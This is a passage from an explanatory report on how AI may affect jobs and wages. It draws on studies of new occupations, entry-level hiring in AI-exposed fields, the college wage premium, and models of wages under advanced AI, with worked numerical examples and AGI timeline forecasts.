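| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs created | Jobs lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

Editions of the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report cover different numbers of countries and jobs, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. But the forecast changed from a net loss in the 2023 edition to a large net gain in the 2025 edition, and both came out after ChatGPT. Nobody can check the forecasts, even those whose target years have passed, because no agency counts the jobs that employers worldwide create and eliminate in the forum's categories. Like other employer surveys, the survey also leaves out firms that don't exist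 yet.

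## Who gets the new jobs, and what do they pay?

Even if new jobs replace every job that AI eliminates, they may go to different people and pay less. A paralegal who loses her job doesn't benefit when a law office two states away hires an AI engineer. In the past, graduates were more likely than other workers to work in new occupations. Since ChatGPT's release, young people have had more trouble getting hired for jobs that AI can do, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

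### Finding the people who do new work

In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues used people's own descriptions of their jobs rather than assuming how many people hold each new title. The descriptions come from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and from an annual Census Bureau survey that covered about 18 million workers between 2011 and 2023.

A program compared each description with the Census Bureau's titles for the same occupation and picked the closest. It matched descriptions by shared strings of letters in the recent survey and by meaning in the old censuses. If the closest title was new but the match was poor, the researchers counted the person as doing existing work. They also treated catch-all titles such as "Aircraft worker, not specified" as old, because vague answers match them too easily. Both choices lower the estimate of new work.

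By this count, 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, and 7.2 percent of workers in 1950 held titles introduced since 1930. Both figures work out to about 3.6 percent of workers for each decade of new titles, and all of these titles predate ChatGPT.

### Graduates, cities and lower-paid services

Education makes the biggest difference to who does new work:

| Group, and whom it is compared with | Difference in the chance of doing new work, in percentage points | The same, within one occupation, industry and county |
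|---|---|---|
| Advanced degree, with high-school graduates | +4.9 | +2.9 |
| Bachelor's degree, with high-school graduates | +5.2 | +1.6 |
| Aged 30–54, with under 30 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| Aged 55–64, with under 30 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Women, with men | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| City dwellers, with rural workers | +1.3 | +0.4 |

Young workers are more likely than older ones to do new work only when we compare people in the same occupation. In the workforce as a whole, people aged 30 to 54 are slightly more likely to do it, probably because many people in their twenties work in shops and restaurants, where few new job titles appear.

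New work has also moved up the pay scale. In 1950, more than 40 percent of the people doing it worked in factory production or office support, which paid mid-level wages. Now more than 40 percent are professionals or managers. But among people with less than four years of college, factory and office jobs fell from more than 40 percent of new work in the 1940s to less than 25 percent today. A larger share of their new work is now in health and personal service jobs, such as mental health aide, which are among the lowest paid.

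### A small premium that fades

People in new job titles earn about 17 percent more than other workers, mostly because new titles tend to appear in well-paid occupations. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, they earn about 1.8 percent more, or $1,080 a year on a salary of $60,000. New titles linked to technology, such as "Database administrator," pay 3.8 percent more than old ones, and other new titles pay 1.0 percent more. Only about a third of people doing new work have technology-linked titles.

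The premium is also smaller for older titles:

| When the title was introduced | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7% | +9.1% | +3.0% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |

Autor and his co-authors attribute this to scarcity. When a specialty is new, few people know how to do it, and employers pay extra for those who do. The extra pay shrinks as more people learn it. But they measured all three groups of titles in the same years, so they didn't observe any title's premium falling. The newest titles might have been better jobs from the start. They think a fading premium is more likely, since it would be a strange coincidence if recent titles were better jobs both inside and outside technology.

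New work may also pay more because capable people, who would have earned more anyway, choose it. To test this, the researchers linked 1.8 million workers between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. People who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people who hadn't, regardless of their job by then. After the researchers also accounted for 1940 pay, the gap shrank to 0.7 percent and was only weakly distinguishable from chance. New work may teach people valuable skills, but these data suggest that the lasting gain is small.

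New occupations open up to people without degrees, though slowly. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026), by Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo, traces about 6,300 technologies through patents and job ads. The share of jobs connected with a technology that require a college degree falls from 57 percent when the technology is new to 34 percent eighty years later.

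### Young people in jobs that AI can do

Young graduates, who would be among the main winners if AI followed the historical pattern, so far seem to be having more trouble than anyone else. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by AI exposure.

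Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. The exposed group was therefore about 19 percent smaller than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in exposed ones. Every older age group grew, with the largest gain, 11 percent, among people aged 35 to 40. In exposed jobs, employers hired fewer young workers rather than pushing out the ones they had. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and stock.

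The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on Anthropic's measure of automation. AI use that complements workers was not linked to slower growth for this age group, and it was linked to slightly faster growth for people in their forties.

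Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the gap, and several other explanations could account for part of it.

**Education.** Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates. When the researchers also accounted for each occupation's share of graduates, a similar gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so this adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect.

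During the pandemic boom, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. This left their relative employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The decline continued for more than three years after the boom's gains were gone, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

ADP's payroll records overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in those records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's annual survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance.

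Employers may hire fewer beginners for remote jobs because beginners are harder to train from a distance, and many remote jobs are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. In the ADP data, however, the link remained.

A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt the young most. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 every year and they all stay, so it has 400 employees aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring by 20 percent, it will have 320 of them four years later, while the number in their forties won't have changed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites researchers who argue that such effects explain some of the entry-level job losses that seem to be caused by AI. A slowdown could produce a gap between occupations if those exposed to AI depend more on people hired straight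 from college. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree.

Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) examines the summer of 2026, when many firms had adopted AI and a new class was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching made the rate nearly two points higher, but that rate hadn't risen significantly either. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so this result is compatible with the payroll data.

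### When companies adopt AI

Comparing companies can show AI's effect on jobs more reliably than comparing occupations, if the companies' decisions to adopt AI didn't depend on their hiring plans. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumé data on 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. It attributes the fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI, relative to those that didn't, mainly to reduced hiring. But the adopters chose to use AI, perhaps for reasons that also changed whom they hired.

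The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which studied GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms employing 38 percent of US programmers. Firms review their software purchases on schedules set in advance, so those with a review due soon after Copilot came out adopted it earlier for reasons unrelated to their need for programmers. A year later, adoption had cut these firms' quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent, with the reduction concentrated in the junior roles with the most coding.

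Copilot had no effect on how many technical workers left or on their total number. A large fall in hiring can leave the total almost unchanged at first. If a firm has 1,000 technical workers and normally hires 30 a quarter, a 29 percent cut in hiring means about 9 fewer hires a quarter, less than 1 percent of its technical workers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the finding does little to promote the product.

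Outside software, senior employment seems to grow more than junior employment shrinks at companies that adopt AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, analyzed 1.25 billion job ads and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They looked at foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI, because a parent company's decision to adopt it is less likely to reflect a single branch's hiring needs. The junior share of the workforce fell at these branches compared with similar branches of other companies, mainly because senior employment grew. Over five years, senior employment rose 6.7 percent and junior employment fell 3 percent, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026).

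At a branch with 50 juniors and 50 seniors, those changes would add about three senior jobs and remove one or two junior ones. Total employment would rise by about 2 percent, and the junior share would fall from 50 to 47.6 percent, mostly because of the added senior jobs.

Findings from other countries are mixed. Germany's ifo Institute reports in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that early-career employment is falling in occupations exposed to AI while total employment is stable. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, also without a visible fall in total employment. But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure, and it found no broad sign that AI had reduced hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a study in which job ads fell in exposed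 occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior than for senior positions. In the US, entry-level employment grew at the small companies that spend heavily on AI.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in programming, and there is weaker evidence that it has done the same in other exposed occupations. Pay has barely changed. Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages at Danish employers that adopted AI and hired fewer people.

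Fewer beginners today could also mean fewer experts later. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that when AI replaces entry-level work and helps experts, the economy benefits if the number of experts stays the same. But juniors learn by working beside experts, so if the best firms hire fewer juniors, the supply of expertise that AI complements could shrink. Some graduates may be going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, though only anecdotes support this.

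### The falling value of a degree

The pay advantage of American college graduates grew for four decades and is now shrinking. A study by José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, found that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. If these figures are in logarithms, as is usual for this measure, graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more.

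Wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, where graduates are more likely to work. The study estimates AI's part in the decline as

contribution = effect of full exposure on wages × difference in exposure between graduates and others.

The effect of full exposure was −0.086. The three economists attribute 28 percent of the 0.051 drop, or about 0.014, to this channel. That implies graduates' exposure is about 17 percentage points higher. The 28 percent isn't a causal estimate, since exposed occupations may have had slower wage growth for other reasons. The blogger who posted the abstract doesn't think AI is driving the change.

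Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo offer another explanation for the weak college wage premium. In their model, graduates earn more when many technologies are new, because they learn to use them faster than other workers. The number of new technologies rose from 25–30 a year before 1970 to nearly 250 in the late 1980s, then fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. The model predicts that the premium would stop growing after 2010, but it explains a sudden fall after 2022 less well. In a separate 2025 study, Chandar attributes much of the slowdown in the premium's growth in recent decades to a decline in graduates' average skills.

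If Hassan and his colleagues are right, a wave of new AI specialties should eventually raise the college premium again, as computers did. The premium's current fall would suggest that AI hasn't created much new work yet, or that the new work doesn't require what colleges teach.

### From a lost job to a new one

People rarely move straight from old kinds of work to new ones. Of those who held long-established job titles in 1940, only 7.2 percent were doing new work in 1950. Of those already doing new work in 1940, 19 percent were in 1950, and many of them had moved on to even newer titles.

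Workers who lose a job usually lose far more pay than the premium for new work would restore. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left shrinking firms in the 1980s suffered lasting losses averaging about 25 percent of their earnings. For an office clerk who earned $48,000, that would be $12,000 a year. If she found new work at $36,000, a 1.8 percent premium would account for about $650 of that salary. Her loss might be smaller today, because many of the Pennsylvania workers lost well-paid factory jobs in a weak economy. Displaced telephone operators who found work took a pay cut closer to 5 percent.

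Clerical workers are likely to have the hardest time. A 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre, cited by Brookings, assessed who could adapt to losing a job to AI, based on factors such as savings, age and transferable skills. They judged that most highly exposed workers, many of them well-paid professionals, could adapt fairly well, but that about 6 million could not, most of them women in clerical and administrative jobs. The growing new occupations for people without degrees are mostly in care and personal services, so a secretary who moves into one may well earn less, even if it pays more than older occupations in the same field. Trades such as electrical work pay better, and data centers have raised wages in them, but the training takes years.

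Retraining can help if it teaches skills that employers already want. Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), reviewed randomized trials of programs that train low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry, such as information technology or health care. The programs raised participants' earnings by more than a tenth, but they screened applicants first, so the results may not carry over to everyone who loses a job. Anna Salomons and colleagues found that adding new skills to vocational courses improved workers' prospects, most of all in occupations exposed to technological change. This finding is about students, so a 55-year-old clerk might not gain as much.

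Strong demand can also bring new work to people where they live. The wartime factories raised the share of manufacturing workers in new job titles by 0.6 percentage points, about twice their effect on all workers. Men born in counties that got a plant earned about 2.5 percent more as adults. People who already lived in those counties were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new work by 1950 than similar people elsewhere. That is 4 more people in every 1,000, so even large government orders moved few existing workers into new occupations within a decade.

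## Could AI do the new jobs as well?

Earlier machines left people an advantage in the new tasks that followed, which needed judgment, language or nimble hands. AI may not, because it is getting better at many kinds of mental work at once, including the work of new occupations. If software can both review contracts and test other contract-review software, the new task of testing doesn't create a job for a person.

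### Horses and tractors

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with farm horses to criticize output per worker, the usual measure of productivity. Suppose a farm harvests 1,000 tons a year with 100 horses, then buys tractors, keeps 10 horses and harvests as much as before. The harvest per horse has risen from 10 tons to 100, but the tractors haven't made horses more valuable. Output per worker can mislead in the same way, as it did at the supermarket that replaced its cashiers with kiosks.

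By the early 1980s Leontief thought computers could replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. He expected them to take over simple mental tasks first and then harder ones, according to a passage in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). A longer passage on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) adds that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

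US employment has grown by more than half since then, so the warning was at best decades early. The computers of his time needed exact instructions, so people still had to do the work that nobody could spell out. AI models learn from examples, so the need for exact instructions no longer protects much office work from automation.

Unlike horses, people pay one another for meals, lessons and haircuts. They can also own machines and vote to tax them, which could keep people out of poverty even if few employers wanted to hire them.

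### Taking over tasks without a fixed limit

Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College, thinks a shortage of work is possible but not inevitable. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) grants that past generations worried too much because they underestimated how much machines raise demand for the tasks people still do. He expects this effect to weaken as machines take over more of those tasks.

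In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind argues that machines keep learning to do tasks that economists thought they couldn't. An influential 2003 paper argued that computers could do routine tasks but not tasks that rely on know-how people can't put into words. Medical diagnosis seemed safe because doctors can't write down all the rules behind their judgments. Some systems now diagnose conditions as accurately as doctors by finding patterns in thousands of past cases, without copying a doctor's reasoning. Susskind therefore assumes that machines will gradually take over more tasks, with no fixed limit. Economists' past mistakes support this assumption, but they don't show how fast machines will take over those tasks.

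Inventing new tasks may not help, because a new task can be made up of smaller pieces of work that people already do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into such pieces, which are much smaller than those in job descriptions. Prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for an AI model, seemed like a new task. But it consists of deciding what you want, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If AI can do each piece and put them together, it can do the new job as soon as it appears. The freelance projects on Upwork are consistent with this, since nearly all their unusual combinations joined tasks that were already common.

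### What very capable AI would do to wages

Korinek and Suh extend the task model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, machines and people are equally productive at any task that machines can do, and more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Suppose the economy has one unit of labor and ten units of machine capacity, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Until machines can do about 91 percent of tasks, their formulas then simplify to

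output = 1 / (m² / 10 + p²)

wage = (output × p)²

where m is the share of tasks that machines can do and p is the share that only people can do.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which the economy needs more of as output grows. Once about 70 percent of tasks are automated, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages fall by almost four fifths from their peak. From about 91 percent on, a person earns only what an equal amount of machine capacity earns. Rising wages during the first 70 percent would therefore be a poor guide to what happens later.

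Investment in machines can delay the fall in wages. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the wage would be 1.2 with 10 units of machine capacity but about 30 with 100 units, because the additional machine work would make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and investment. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

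Their simulations show how much the outcome depends on speed:

- Wages rose indefinitely when machines became able to do 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grew by about 2 percent a year.
- When AGI arrived after 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before machines could do the last tasks.
- When AGI arrived after five years, the collapse came after about three.
- When a burst of automation left many hard tasks for people, wages collapsed but began to recover around the ninth year, after investment had caught up.

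These results change if the economy needs resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When such resources received 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years even with slow automation, and by year 25 workers were no longer scarcer than machines. AI that speeds up research can make wages grow again after a collapse, because better technology raises everyone's productivity. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group that machines can't match may earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls.

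### Paid by the computer they replace

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches similar conclusions by a different route. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, once AGI exists and computing power, or compute, is plentiful,

highest possible wage = compute needed to do the worker's job × price of compute.

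An employer would never pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Restrepo distinguishes work that limits growth, such as producing energy and food, from work the economy could grow without, such as hospitality and design. An economy can't keep growing while its energy supply stays fixed, so it eventually becomes worthwhile to use computing power for all the growth-limiting work. People might keep some of the other work, but the same ceiling applies to their pay.

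Labor's share of income then falls toward zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't grow with it. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ or more. At 10¹⁶, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If compute doubled every year, computers would catch up in a little over 16 years, and labor's share could then be at most half. If a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, catching up would take about 23 years. This calculation is rough, since AI may need far more or less compute than a brain to do the same work.

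Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. But he is comparing their earnings with those in an economy with no computers at all, like the first row of the table. Workers could still lose most of what they earn just before machines take over the last tasks. The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If AI companies outbid the zone for land and energy, its workers couldn't go on as before.

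### Comparative advantage, with numbers

Optimists often reply that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Susskind explains the argument by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spends knitting is an hour he can't spend playing football. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, people could still do some tasks while AI systems do more valuable ones.

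Suppose a computer-controlled machine could do an hour of human care work in 12 minutes. Hiring a carer for an hour then frees 12 minutes of computer time. If the computer rents for $50 an hour, the employer saves $10 and will pay the carer up to that much. If the rent falls to $2, the carer can earn at most $0.40 an hour. Over a 2,000-hour year, her maximum income would fall from $20,000 to $800.

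| Computer's rent per hour | Highest wage if an hour of care frees 0.2 computer hours | Highest wage if it frees 0.02 computer hours |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| $50 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| $10 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| $2 | $0.40 | $0.04 |

At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, no employer would hire her once the rent fell below $36.25, even though she could still do useful work. Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something worthwhile, but not that it pays enough to live on. Autor and colleagues note that wages could fall to the cost of renting a machine, which may be too little to survive on. Horses probably kept a comparative advantage in something too, but an owner won't keep a horse that saves $2 of tractor time a day and eats $5 of feed.

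A lower rent for computers does less harm than the table suggests, because it also makes goods cheaper. Whether a computer rents for $50 or $2 an hour, an hour of care buys whatever the computer can produce in 12 minutes. But the prices of housing, food and energy depend partly on land and materials. If the carer's apartment still costs $1,500 a month, she can't pay for it with $0.40 an hour. She is worse off in the second column, where AI does her work ten times faster, because an hour of care then buys only a tenth as much, even of the goods that computers make.

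### How long will computing power be scarce?

Human wages would hold up for longer if AI companies had more profitable uses for every computer than replacing a carer. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute holds back automation, employers replace people gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and a lack of know-how holds back automation instead, a skill can suddenly lose much of its value when AI learns the last task that depended on it.

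But manufacturers can make more computers, so scarcity is probably temporary. In Korinek and Suh's model, when AI suddenly becomes capable of many tasks, the companies that own the right chips earn very high returns, which encourages others to build more. Wages fall while the new chips replace workers. If there are still tasks that AI can't do, wages recover once those workers have all moved to them.

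Falling prices suggest that the scarcity is easing quickly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies have cut the price per token, a small unit of text, about 200-fold a year. At that pace, text that costs $50 to produce today would cost 25 cents in a year. The cost of a finished task has fallen less, because agents that work for hours use far more tokens than chatbots do.

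### Weak links

A task that AI does badly can hold back the rest of a job, so the person who does it becomes more valuable as AI improves. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude that pay can rise while machines take over part of a job, and that measures of AI exposure that simply add up tasks overstate job losses.

The worker with four two-hour tasks gains when a machine takes over one of them, and she gains even more if machines can do three of them as well as she did. She can then spend all eight hours on the fourth task and do it four times as well, which quadruples total output and makes her worth much more to her employer. But once a machine can do the fourth task as well as she does in a whole day, her employer gains nothing by keeping her. Her pay could therefore be near its peak shortly before her job disappears.

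People may even lose tasks that they still do better than AI. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, several of which AI can complete in a row without a person. Suppose an AI agent drafts a contract, a paralegal checks the client's details, and the agent sends it out. If her check prevents $3 worth of errors but interrupting the agent costs $5 of her time, the office will let the agent do all three steps. In this model, AI's gains also come in jumps, when it becomes reliable enough to complete a longer series of steps. A long period with little change could therefore be followed by rapid change.

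Over the long run, essential tasks may also become targets for automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves as it collects data. When tasks can't easily replace one another, better machines raise wages, but crowding people into fewer tasks lowers them by exactly as much. Wages therefore stagnate while output grows explosively, even though the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly. Wages can keep growing if tasks replace one another easily enough, because then the economy may never need to automate all of them. Weak links are a good reason to expect demand for people during the transition, but not to expect that demand to last forever.

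### Services that people want from people

Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet chess is more popular than it has been for decades. Susskind points out that spectators want to watch people compete, just as some buyers want a suit hand-sewn by a tailor. He also distinguishes feeling someone's suffering from recognizing it, and a dying person may want company from someone who can feel theirs. If customers care that a human provides a service, no amount of compute can fully replace the provider, and Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply.

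Restrepo doubts that many customers will insist on a human. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Susskind also expects tastes to shift as AI improves, and thinks people might come to admire music because an AI composed it. He suspects that many professionals confuse how they have always solved a problem with what the client wants. People who file their taxes with software, for example, didn't need to deal with an accountant.

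How much pay this work could provide depends on how much people spend on it. Suppose customers insist on a human for services that make up 20 percent of all spending, and the providers receive all of that money. Labor's share of income would then be 20 percent instead of 60, so total income would have to triple for total pay to stay the same. That could happen if AI makes the economy much richer, but the owners of AI would receive most of the income, so workers would depend on how those owners spend it. Those owners may live in other countries. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, about an eighth of output goes to foreign owners as fees.

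Law and custom can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Susskind both give the example of judges. Some people believe that only a human should judge another human, even if AI becomes more accurate and less biased. Such beliefs could keep judges and priests employed for a long time, though neither group is large.

A government could limit automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year AGI scenario, this keeps wages growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses nearly all the output it could have produced.

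### Physical work and robots

Physical work looks like the safest alternative for displaced office workers over the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030, and nearly one in five people in those occupations is unemployed. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher.

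In that scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total pay is about the same (1.32 × 45 / 60 = 0.99). The researchers don't treat this scenario as a prediction or attach a probability to it. The model also leaves out advances in robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots improved quickly too, electricians and builders would face the same competition as paralegals.

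Robots are improving, but mostly in controlled conditions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

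A care home or a half-finished building is less predictable than a production line, and mistakes there can injure someone. Robots can also be too expensive to compete with a cleaner even when they are more productive than people, as with the laundry-folding robots Susskind mentions. A language model can serve millions of customers as soon as it is ready, whereas someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot. Physical work will therefore probably last longer than office work, but nothing in these results suggests that robots will never be able to do it.

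### How fast is the boundary moving?

So far, people have kept finding new things to do at work. Noahpinion describes a 2026 study by Hartley and colleagues in which people in jobs more exposed to AI were more afraid of losing them, but the researchers found no link between exposure and actual job loss. This evidence comes from a time when people were still needed for the new tasks, so it can't show what employers will do when AI can do those tasks too.

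The Remote Labor Index tests how close AI is to that point by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

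An increase of this size can turn AI from a waste of time into a useful substitute. Suppose a freelancer's project, like the law office's contracts, takes ten hours by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes one hour, and if the agent fails, she must still spend ten hours doing the project herself. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first would take 10.75 hours on average, longer than doing the work by hand. At 41.3 percent, it would take about 6.9 hours, saving almost a third of her time.

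The index leaves out a large part of most jobs. It covers projects that someone can complete remotely and hand over, so it excludes physical work, long relationships with clients and the daily work of running a team. The client has already decided what to order, which is often the hard part. A score of 41.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 41.3 percent of jobs, or even of freelancers' work. But many new AI-related jobs, such as connecting a model to a company's software, resemble the projects in the index.

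Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all mental work differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Both groups answered in April and May, before Fable 5.2's result.

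Leaders of AI companies have given much earlier dates for AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it might be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 of "a few thousand days", which would mean the early 2030s if he meant about three thousand. Amodei thought it might come as early as 2026, but at the end of that year the best agent still falls short on more than half of the index's projects. All three run companies that gain investors and customers if people believe these forecasts. Hinton, whose forecast for radiologists failed, estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043.

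The public expects large but less dramatic changes soon. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors asked 10,980 US adults when AI would master various mental tasks and how widely people would use it. In their model, the median answers imply that in 2030 GDP would be 8 percent higher than without AI, and employment in office and professional work would be 4 percent lower.

Employers could give AI the new jobs before it reaches the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, which requires AI to beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A law office, for example, could stop hiring people to check contracts as soon as AI does that one task acceptably for less money. Many new occupations could therefore go to AI well before 2050, even if the panel's median forecast is right.
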